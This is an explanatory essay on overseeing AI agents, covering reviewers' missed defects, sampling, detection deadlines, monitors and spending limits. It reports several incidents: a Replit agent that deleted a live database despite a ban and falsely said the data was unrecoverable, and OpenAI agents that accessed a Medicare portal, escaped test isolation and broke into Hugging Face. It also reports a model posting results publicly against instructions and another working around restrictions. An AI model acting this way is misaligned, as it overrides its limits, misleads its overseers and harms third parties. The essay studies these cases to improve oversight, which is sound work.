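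In one task, an agent had to add up gym members' charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. A good test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

To resolve a defect like this, a reviewer usually has to think of the right test, run it, recognise what the result means and repair the code. The 71 attempts ended as follows:

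| How the review ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed it | 28 |

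Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. They usually failed because their checks could not have revealed the defect, and they seldom suspected this. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they recognised the defect more often and their checks seemed better targeted. Between the rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Learning that they had missed something probably helped, but practice may have helped too, and the study had no comparison group that did both rounds without seeing the results.

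A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so this is only a hint that one good result can undo the effect.

Success depended so much on the defect that the overall rate is a poor guide to how reviewers do in general. Nine of 12 participants found the problem with refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that the agent had merged back-to-back gym classes. Skill also mattered. The six beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with agents made no clear difference.

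The owner of our firm would therefore do better to start by naming an error the agent might have made and working out what would reveal it, rather than by asking whether the spreadsheet looks right. If she suspects that the agent mishandled credit notes, for example, she can pick one and check whether the supplier's balance went down.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time on repairs, but careful checking is slow, and agents can produce work much faster than people can check it.

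*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a shared project, which someone usually reviews before they are added. By the end of the study, engineers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

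The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of all pull requests at first and 21% at the end. The typical reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews a month as before but approved twice as many changes without commenting. Someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, so these approvals don't prove that people stopped checking. But reviewers who had twice as much to read and didn't comment more often were probably reading less closely.

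The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but somebody must notice a problem before reversing a change, so an unnoticed defect can stay in the code for months without affecting the figure. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools.

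### Second reviewers, human and AI

A second person can repeat a review later, which isn't possible with a live watch. If two reviewers each have an independent 80% chance of catching an error, at least one of them will catch it 96% of the time. A second review helps less when both people share a misunderstanding. For example, two people who both think freight belongs under packaging will approve the same wrong entries.

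AI reviewers may have more blind spots in common than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Different AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper far more often than different human reviewers did. But of the points that only AI reviewers raised, the scientists judged 81.8% to be correct. This suggests that adding an AI reviewer to a human one is useful, and that adding a third AI reviewer to two others is less useful. The figures themselves may not apply to checking an agent's accounts, which is a different job from reviewing a scientific paper.

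Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on agents' code. Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family each examined 90 changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed the ordinary tests, but after correcting the labels, the researchers counted 55 as wrong. They ran each model at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Opus, which did best, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at either setting.

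False alarms were so rare that a rejection was worth taking seriously, but an approval meant much less. If a sixth of incoming changes were wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, 83% of all changes would be correct, compared with 91% of those Opus accepted at high effort. Asking the same model again probably wouldn't help much, since Opus gave the same verdict every time when the researchers repeated 20 of the high-effort reviews.

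These results may be too harsh on the AI reviewers. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked for, so a reviewer who accepted one may have been right. The study also included no human reviewers for comparison. Two of its three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses an AI model to review code, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although the findings do little to promote the product.

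What an AI reviewer can catch also depends on what it can compare the work with. In three very small experiments, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five functions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the subject was. In one experiment, the reviewer compared the code with a written description of it, not with its own knowledge. A reviewer model with only the spreadsheet would be similarly limited. If the owner also gives it the invoices and the firm's category rules, it can compare every entry with them.

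She would still have to decide which of its comments to act on. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. Developers may have ignored some good suggestions, but somebody had to spend time on the bad ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews of papers submitted to AAAI-26, an AI research conference. Of the survey respondents, 53.9% found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught.

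### Checking a sample

When there is too much work to check, a reviewer can take a sample. Suppose each action has a probability p of being wrong, and she recognises a wrong action with probability q when she checks it. One check then reveals an error with probability pq and reveals nothing with probability 1 − pq. If the actions are independent, the probability that n checks all reveal nothing is (1 − pq)^n. The chance that she catches at least one error is therefore:

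1 − (1 − pq)^n

If 1% of actions are wrong and the reviewer recognises 80% of the errors she checks, her chance of catching at least one error in a sample of 100 actions is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. To reach 95%, she would have to check 373 actions, more than the agent took on the supplier accounts. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 39% of silent defects. If she recognised only that share of errors, her chance with 100 checks would fall to 32%.

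The 55% is her chance of finding at least one error. On average, she will find only 27% of the errors, because her 100 checks cover a third of the 300 actions and she recognises 80% of the errors among those she checks. Finding nothing is also weak reassurance, since it would happen 45% of the time even if 1% of the actions were errors.

Sampling works better for mistakes that the agent keeps making. Suppose freight bills make up 5% of the firm's entries and the agent files every one under packaging. An accountant who checks 20 random entries a month and recognises the mistake 80% of the time has a 56% chance of finding it in the first month and a 91% chance within three. But if she believes that freight belongs under packaging, she won't recognise the mistake however many entries she checks.

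She can also check some kinds of action more than others. Two of the three errors are among the 30 emails and payments. If she checks all 30 against the suppliers' requests and account details and recognises 80% of the errors, she will find 1.6 errors on average, compared with 0.8 from a random sample of 100 actions. Both methods come too late to stop the email.

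## When does the timing of detection decide the outcome?

Whether the owner of our firm can still correct an error when she finds it depends on two lengths of time. Time to detect runs from the erroneous action to the moment someone notices it. Time to harm runs from the same action to the moment when nobody can prevent or undo the damage any more. The person also has to decide what to do and then do it, so oversight prevents a harm only if:

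time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents involving agents, proposes almost the same test. It compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time the alert and the stop mechanism take. The paper also recommends testing under a realistic workload, with several runs at once. Suppose the owner supervises four agents in turn and spends ten minutes on each. If one of them pays the wrong account just after she moves on, she won't see it for 30 minutes, which is all the time the bank allows for a recall.

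### Three errors and their deadlines

The wrong category doesn't have to be corrected by any near deadline, so a review after the run is soon enough. Watching live might reveal the error two hours earlier, but that would gain the owner almost nothing. Step approval could also stop it, but only if the agent asked for approval before every entry.

The owner has 30 minutes after the payment to reach the bank. If she is watching and notices the wrong account within five minutes, she has 25 left to confirm the mistake and call. If she instead reviews the work as soon as the two-hour run finishes, and needs ten minutes to find the payment and reach the bank, she will be in time only if the agent paid in the last 20 minutes of the run. Assuming the payment was equally likely to come at any moment, the chance of that is 20/120, or one in six.

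Once the agent has sent the email, the time to harm is zero, so watching it go out doesn't help. An undo function or a delay before sending would lengthen that time. With step approval, the email isn't sent until the owner approves it, so the owner can take an hour to look up which supplier asked for the list.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment, a delivered message or a changed record "records consent too late". They are right about the message, but a checkpoint after a payment or a changed record can still come early enough to change the outcome.

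### From deadlines to expected loss

All these times vary from run to run, and averages can hide the cases that matter. Suppose that nine times out of ten the owner recalls a wrong payment within 10 minutes, but one time in ten she is in a meeting and takes two hours. Her average is 21 minutes, well inside the limit, yet she loses one payment in ten. A better measure is the probability of being in time, which enters the expected loss like this:

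expected loss = Σ p·h·[1 − q·P(in time)] + cost of supervision

Σ is the sum over all the errors the agent might make. For each error, p is the chance that the agent makes it, h is the harm it does if nobody stops it, and q is the chance that the person notices it at all. If she does notice it, P(in time) is the chance that she notices early enough to stop the harm.

To isolate the effect of timing, suppose the owner notices half of the errors she has a chance to see, whichever way she supervises. The agent makes all three errors, so p is 1 for each. The wrong category would cost $60, the email $500 and the payment $2,000, and an hour of her time is worth $40. She needs half an hour to approve the 30 emails and payments, half an hour to review the finished work, or two hours to watch the agent work. The agent sends its email in a single command, so a watcher cannot stop it.

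| Expected loss | No supervision | Approving emails and payments | Watching live | Reviewing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | $60 | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Email | $500 | $250 | $500 | $500 |
| Payment | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,833 |
| Her time | $0 | $20 | $80 | $20 |
| Total | $2,560 | $1,330 | $1,610 | $2,383 |

Because the formula multiplies q by P(in time), attention can't make up for bad timing. A reviewer who missed nothing would still lose $2,187, because the email would already be gone, and the payment would be gone five times out of six.

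Good timing can't make up for inattention either. If the owner refused only 13.6% of the bad requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, approving emails and payments would cost her a total of $2,240. In this example, approval is cheaper than watching only if she catches at least 39% of the bad requests.

The best choice also depends on how likely errors are. If each of these errors occurred in only one run in twenty, no supervision would cost $128 a run on average. Watching would cost about $157, mostly for her own time, and approval about $86. She could also combine approval with a review at the end, which would catch some wrong categories that approval never covers. In the original example, this reduces the total to $1,237, provided that missing a payment once doesn't make her more likely to miss it again.

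### Harm that accumulates

Each of the three errors happens once, but agents can also repeat an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways in which errors spread through long tasks. In one, which it calls contamination, the agent keeps a wrong value and reuses it later.

Suppose the agent saves the wrong account number in a supplier's record and then pays that supplier every ten minutes, twelve times in all. The bank can recall any payment less than 30 minutes old.

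| When the owner stops the agent and calls the bank | Payments made | Recalled | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes after the first payment | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 65 minutes | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 125 minutes, after the run | 12 | 2 | 10 |

Detection after 65 minutes is too late to save the first payment, but it still saves eight others. The bank can recall three of them, and the agent hasn't made the other five yet. If the agent were sending confidential price lists instead, she could recall none of them, and it would send one more for every ten minutes of delay. Early detection would limit the loss but not prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about far larger failures, where stopping the source may not undo the earlier consequences.

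For this kind of harm, h in the formula grows with the time to detect, so a person who misses the first deadline still has good reason to hurry.

### Alarms in chemical plants

Plant engineers have long worked with a similar deadline, called process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The safety system should be fast enough to act within that period even in the worst case.

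In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) estimate this period by dividing the difference between the value that sets off the alarm and the value at which the hazard occurs by the rate of change. In one plant, an alarm sounds when gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C, and the design limit is 120°C. If the gas warmed by 4°C a minute, operators would have ten minutes. Real rates change as a fault develops, so the engineers also simulate the plant.

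Operators then have to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, all within that time. Under an industry guideline, they need at least 20 to 30 minutes if the plant is to rely on an alarm for safety. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a distillation unit, and all three left much less time. They concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safety layer in those cases, however good the operators were. The next layer in such a plant is an automatic shutdown.

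By this guideline, the 30 minutes for recalling a payment are only just enough for a person, even with an alarm. The owner may need less time, because calling a bank is simpler than controlling a chemical plant. But Akintoye and Harrow count from when the alarm sounds. The owner has no alarm, and her 30 minutes start when the agent pays, so she may spend most of them without knowing that anything is wrong.

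Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* advises designers to leave a margin for equipment that responds more slowly as it ages. People can also slow down within a single session, as McWilliams and Ward found with drivers of partly automated cars, so a supervisor who is fast enough in the first ten minutes may be too slow in the second hour.

### Faults in cars

When a car develops a fault, there is often no time for a person to respond. The industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) describes as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than this interval. The car's systems do both, so neither step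 includes time for a human decision.

*A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies the same intervals to cyberattacks on cars. Restarting software elsewhere, one part of the automatic response, took up to 1.71 seconds in its measurements. *AIR* (2026) does something similar for software that automatically handles AI agents' incidents, measuring the time to confirm an incident separately from the time to contain it and recover.

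Each component that a safety function depends on also adds a delay. Organisations have the same problem when an employee who spots a wrong payment needs a manager's permission to call the bank. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) notes that human decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time in a security incident. Giving the employee permission beforehand may therefore save more time than a faster alert would.

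### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of how long people take to step in when a car is driving itself. Take-over time ran from the moment the car asked the driver to take over, or a critical event occurred, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

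The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, and people generally seem to use the time they have. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with three seconds to respond took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven took 3.04. So a designer can't measure a person's response time once and subtract it from every deadline. Holding a phone or another device also added 1.33 seconds to the response time, while drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time.

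Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some individuals can take much longer than the average and that collisions are outliers. The formula therefore uses the probability of being in time instead of an average.

If a computer-use agent leaves the wrong address on the screen for ten seconds before it clicks send, an owner who recognises the mistake at once should have time to press stop. The studies are little help in estimating how long an owner would take to recognise it, because the drivers were reacting to an alarm or an obvious event. The researchers also timed only the driver's first response, whether or not it was correct, and almost all of them used simulators.

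### How long attackers go unnoticed

Security teams measure dwell time, which is how long an attacker spends inside a network before anyone detects the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, reports a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and a median of 122 days for espionage. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody found, so the true durations may be longer.

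Dwell time measures how long an attacker goes undetected, but whether detection came too late depends on what the attacker is doing. A spy who copies files every week does more harm the longer he stays, so finding him on day 60 is still much better than finding him on day 122. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, can finish locking them in under five minutes. In that case, a team that detects it after an hour is too late to prevent the harm, even though an hour is a short dwell time.

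Deadlines can also shrink while defenders keep working at the same speed. Some criminals break into a network and then hand their access to another group, which does the serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A team that responds within two hours could often have prevented the hand-off in 2022, but would usually have been too late in 2025. A faster agent can likewise leave its supervisor too little time to intervene, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops may not work when agents act at superhuman speed.

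People who review an agent's work afterwards also face a deadline, because records disappear. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days in organisations that normally kept logs for 90. If our firm deletes its agent's traces after 90 days, auditors in the fifth month can still find a wrong category in the spreadsheet, but they may not be able to explain how it got there.

### When nobody knows the deadline

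The criterion is only useful if the owner can estimate the time to harm, and often she can't. The supplier who received the wrong price list may delete it unread or forward it to a competitor within a minute. Even car engineers, who can record exactly when a fault occurs, rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. When Akintoye and Harrow don't know the pressure at which a vessel would fail, they use its design limit as a cautious estimate.

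Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to judge beforehand how reversible agents' actions are. With AI assistance, they drafted ratings that placed 536 agent tools in five classes. They put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes deliberately sending content to outsiders. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, also with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft on only 75 and chose a less reversible class for 67. Some of the differences were about whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it, both of which depend on the organisation as well as the tool.

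Later work can also make an agent's mistake harder to correct. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later changes. Even the wrong category gets harder to correct once the owner has used the totals in a tax return, because she then has to correct the return too.

Published descriptions of agents give customers little help in planning for recovery. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, guides and other public documents. They found clear information about monitoring records in 37 of them, about checkpoint placement in 6 and about recovery in only 2. The developers may have had recovery procedures they didn't describe, but customers can't base their plans on those.

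The other side of the inequality is easier to measure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that tests of oversight measure how long people take, whether they detect errors and how well they recover. The owner can also time herself on practice runs with planted errors. When she doesn't know the time to harm, she can assume it is zero until she learns more. Waghmare and Sufi similarly put a tool in the least reversible class if they have no rating or trusted description for it. Such caution leads to more approval requests, and therefore more approval fatigue.

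### One action with several deadlines

A single action can also do several kinds of harm. If the agent pays the wrong account, the money is recoverable for 30 minutes. The supplier it should have paid may charge a late fee at the end of the month. If the agent put confidential details in the payment reference, the stranger who received the money may have read them at once.

Waghmare and Sufi classify each action by its least reversible effect. This is a sensible way to decide whether the agent should ask first, but it can make later detection look pointless. The owner who discovers the payment after two hours has lost her chance to recall it, but she can still pay the right supplier in time to avoid the late fee. She can't recall the email either, but if she calls the recipient promptly, she might persuade them to delete it. Each harm in the formula therefore needs its own h and P(in time).

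The table below matches deadlines to ways of overseeing an agent. The half-hour boundary follows the guideline for plant operators, so a simple task with a good alarm may allow a shorter one. If an action can cause several harms, the shortest deadline for a serious harm decides whether someone must check before the agent acts, and the longer deadlines decide whether a later review is still worthwhile.

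| Time to harm | Example | Oversight it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| None: the harm is done when the agent acts | An email with confidential prices | Step approval, or a rule that blocks the action |
| Seconds to a few minutes | A command that starts deleting shared files | An automated monitor that can stop the agent, or step approval |
| Up to about half an hour | A payment the bank can recall for 30 minutes | Live supervision with an alert, or step approval if the sum is large |
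| Hours or days | An order that ships tomorrow | Review soon after the run, with someone responsible for doing it on time |
| Weeks or longer | A wrong category in the spreadsheet | After-the-fact review, before anyone relies on the result |
| Different for each repetition | Payments that reuse a wrong account number | An early check, a limit on the total, and a way to stop the run |
| Unknown | A tool the firm has not used before | Step approval until the firm knows more |

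## What is lost when an agent runs unattended?

When nobody is watching an agent, its errors go unnoticed until somebody happens to look or the damage reaches someone else. In two incidents in June and July 2026, OpenAI took 54 days and 9 days to find out what its agents had done. In an earlier incident, a customer of the software company Replit found out much sooner and got his data back.

### A deleted database

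In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin was working with the agent daily and describing the project on the social network X, so he soon noticed. The agent told him the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked.

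Watching live would probably not have saved the database, because a command like this can finish in seconds and its text may not show that it will empty a database. Approving each step would have given Lemkin time to ask what the command did. His ban on changes was only an instruction, and the agent was still able to make them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate the databases that agents use for development from the live ones.

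The agent's false claim that the data was unrecoverable could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost data that he could have restored with Replit's own tool. An agent's claim that something cannot be fixed needs checking as much as its claim that a job is finished.

### Files from a Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent had trouble getting the figures, and on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia) it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without authorisation and copied non-public files. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patients' records, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to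 Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

Someone watching this run live could have stopped the agent before it reached the portal, because it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. But OpenAI later had to search billions of runs to find this one. At one minute per run, a person working full-time would need more than 9,000 years to check one billion.

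OpenAI began that search only because of the Hugging Face breach in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released by the Australian government, makes it possible to work out where the time went:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the agent entering the portal to OpenAI recording the incident | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 days |
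| From the email arriving to staff seeing it | 1.5 days |
| From staff seeing it to the portal going offline | 4 days |

Detection took 54 of the roughly 88 days before the portal went offline. If OpenAI had noticed the agent's access on the first day but responded at the same speed, the portal would still have stayed online for more than a month. OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems hadn't detected the access either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

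The review produced an account of what the agent had done, but it could not make the files secret again. The account also changed. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys), but A News' summary of the company's statement at the end of that month lists credentials among the things the agent accessed.

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that this had let the company notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is a large improvement if the 48 hours ran from the access itself, but evidence only of faster reporting if they ran from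 its discovery.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents in these tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them complete their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

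People at OpenAI had seen warnings well before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to the tests, and those on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the service offline that day and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

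OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach, and staff investigated an alert two weeks before it. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another. This mistake was harder to see at the time, because agents that are supposed to practise hacking will set off security alerts even when they behave as intended.

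Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, with software that uses AI to pick out suspicious activity. It ended the attack two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this took hours instead of the usual days. At ten seconds per event, a person would need more than 47 hours just to read them.

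The first AI models Hugging Face tried for part of that review refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Anyone who relies on reviewing an agent's work afterwards should check beforehand whether their tools can do it.

The review showed what the attacker had done but did not identify the attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Either company would have found it harder to link the agents to the attack using only its own records.

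### Errors that only look reversible

Lemkin could restore his database because a copy existed. Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, which made the copies useless, but it could not do the same for the private code. Restoring a leaked file or removing it from a public page does not delete the copies that other people have made.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case of this from the company's own research. OpenAI had told a model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the model also posted them to a public project where people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Although OpenAI quickly closed the post, other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. This leak helped other researchers, but a trade secret would have spread in the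 same way.

Reversing an agent's action may not undo all the harm. If an agent emails a price list to the wrong supplier, the supplier may read it or save the attachment before the email is recalled. Restoring a database can also leave losses, such as orders that customers could not place while it was missing. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring an old copy may erase a colleague's later work.

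An undo button is enough only when the effects of an agent's work have stayed inside the system the button controls. Before relying on one, the owner of our firm should ask who could have seen or used the result in the meantime.

### Holding work until someone looks

The owner doesn't have to watch the agent to get a chance to stop it. She can let it prepare emails and payments but release them only after she has reviewed them. In the earlier calculation of expected loss, reviewing everything after the run cost her $2,383, mainly because the review came too late for the email and usually for the payment. If the software holds both until her review and she still notices half the errors, the loss is:

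$30 (category) + $250 (email) + $1,000 (payment) + $20 (her time) = $1,300

She reviews for the same half hour and is no more observant, but her review now comes early enough to stop all three errors. This is about as good as approving each email and payment during the run, which cost $1,330, and she can choose when to review. However, suppliers get their money later, and if the agent needs a supplier's answer before it can continue, holding the email also delays the rest of the job.

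A dry run, in which the software lists what a command would do without doing it, helps when the consequences are hard to see. A warning that a command would delete every record in a live database is much easier to understand than the command itself. However, an agent may act differently if it repeats the task. When OpenAI replayed earlier runs, they did not always lead to the same actions. The owner should therefore have the software carry out the exact list she approved, rather than ask the agent to do the task again.

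Information can also change between the check and the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* points out that even a short delay can cause an agent to act on outdated information. For example, a supplier might change its bank account after the owner reviews a payment but before the software sends it. For large payments, the software could recheck the details just before sending.

A fixed delay is simpler, but it works only if it is long enough for someone to look. Suppose emails wait in the outbox for an hour and the owner looks every two hours. If the agent writes them at random times, she will see half of them before they go out. With a two-hour delay, she would see them all. An hour's delay doesn't help at two in the morning, when she is asleep, so it would be better to hold those emails until she has opened the outbox.

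### Snapshots, limits and permissions

For work that stays inside the firm's systems, a snapshot can replace the wait. The software saves a copy before the agent starts, and the owner restores it if necessary. The copy must be somewhere the agent cannot delete it, and she should practise restoring it before she needs to. Several snapshots during the run are better than one, because she can then return to the last good state without losing all two hours of work.

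A spending limit reduces the damage even if nobody notices an error. In the earlier example of a wrong account number, the agent paid the same stranger twelve times, once every ten minutes. Suppose each payment is $500. If the owner discovers the problem five minutes after the run, the bank can recall two payments and she loses $5,000. With a $1,500 limit, the agent stops after three payments. All three are too old to recall by the time she returns, so she loses $1,500.

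The dollar limit doesn't stop a single wrong payment below $1,500, and it doesn't apply to emails. The owner could also limit the number of emails, or allow the agent to write only to people who have written to the firm that week. Either rule might still let a price list go to the wrong supplier, but it would keep the list from going to hundreds.

Narrow permissions limit an agent to the powers its job requires. To handle the supplier accounts, the agent needs to prepare payments, but not to release them or change the firm's bank details. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* notes that two sets of tools can support the same work but differ greatly in how much damage the agent could cause and how easily someone could inspect or reverse its actions. A tool that can only add a payment to a queue is safer than full access to the online bank, and it leaves a clearer record than a series of mouse clicks.

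Permissions also have to hold when the agent cannot finish its task without breaking them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and concluded afterwards that nobody should assume any single control is fully reliable. A small firm faces less risk from an agent that only files invoices, but combining a narrow permission with a spending limit still makes sense.

### Monitors that pause a run

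An automated monitor can check thousands of runs that no person has time to follow. Claude Code's automated check, for example, allows or blocks each action. OpenAI found that judging actions one at a time was not enough for a model that worked for hours or days. In one case, a series of steps that could each look acceptable added up to an attempt to obtain other competitors' private solutions.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and decides whether the agent may continue. The user then has some of an approver's powers without having to approve every action.

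The published evidence for the monitor is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases of model misbehavior and says its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, but gives no percentage. It rated all the remaining misses low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating seems to depend partly on luck.

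OpenAI reported no serious failures in the several weeks after it restored limited access, but it published this on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The company had mostly used this kind of monitoring on employees' coding work, not on research runs like those behind the attack. It has since extended its monitoring and claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but people received an alert on 27 June and let the tests continue.

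A new OpenAI rule addresses that problem more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the tests carried on despite the uncertainty. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. A response within an hour would have been fast enough for a break-in that took days to develop, but too slow to recall our owner's payment.

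False alarms are more disruptive when nobody is there to dismiss them. A monitor that wrongly paused one action in a thousand would interrupt about a quarter of all 300-action runs. An agent paused at midnight would do nothing until morning. The first version of OpenAI's safeguards caused unnecessary interruptions, which the company is still trying to reduce.

The monitor would probably also miss the errors in the supplier accounts. It looks for a model exceeding its limits, and an agent that sends a price list to the wrong supplier may just be doing its assigned task badly.

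### What unattended work is worth

The model that OpenAI had to pause also disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but kept it looking for ways around restrictions.

Mathematics suits unattended work because a failed attempt does little harm and other people can check a proof before anyone relies on it. The agent can try a thousand bad ideas overnight without anyone having to see them. Its access to anything beyond the problem, such as the internet or other people's files, does need supervision.

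For an ordinary business, the main benefit of reviewing afterwards is time. If the owner's agent does the supplier accounts 100 times a year, watching every run takes 200 hours and reviewing the results takes 50. If each of the three errors occurs in one run in twenty, holding the emails and payments until her review would bring her expected cost to $84 a run, including her time, compared with $157 for watching and $128 for no supervision. She would also have 150 more hours a year than if she watched, which she could spend on work she can't delegate.

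## How often should an agent stop to be checked?

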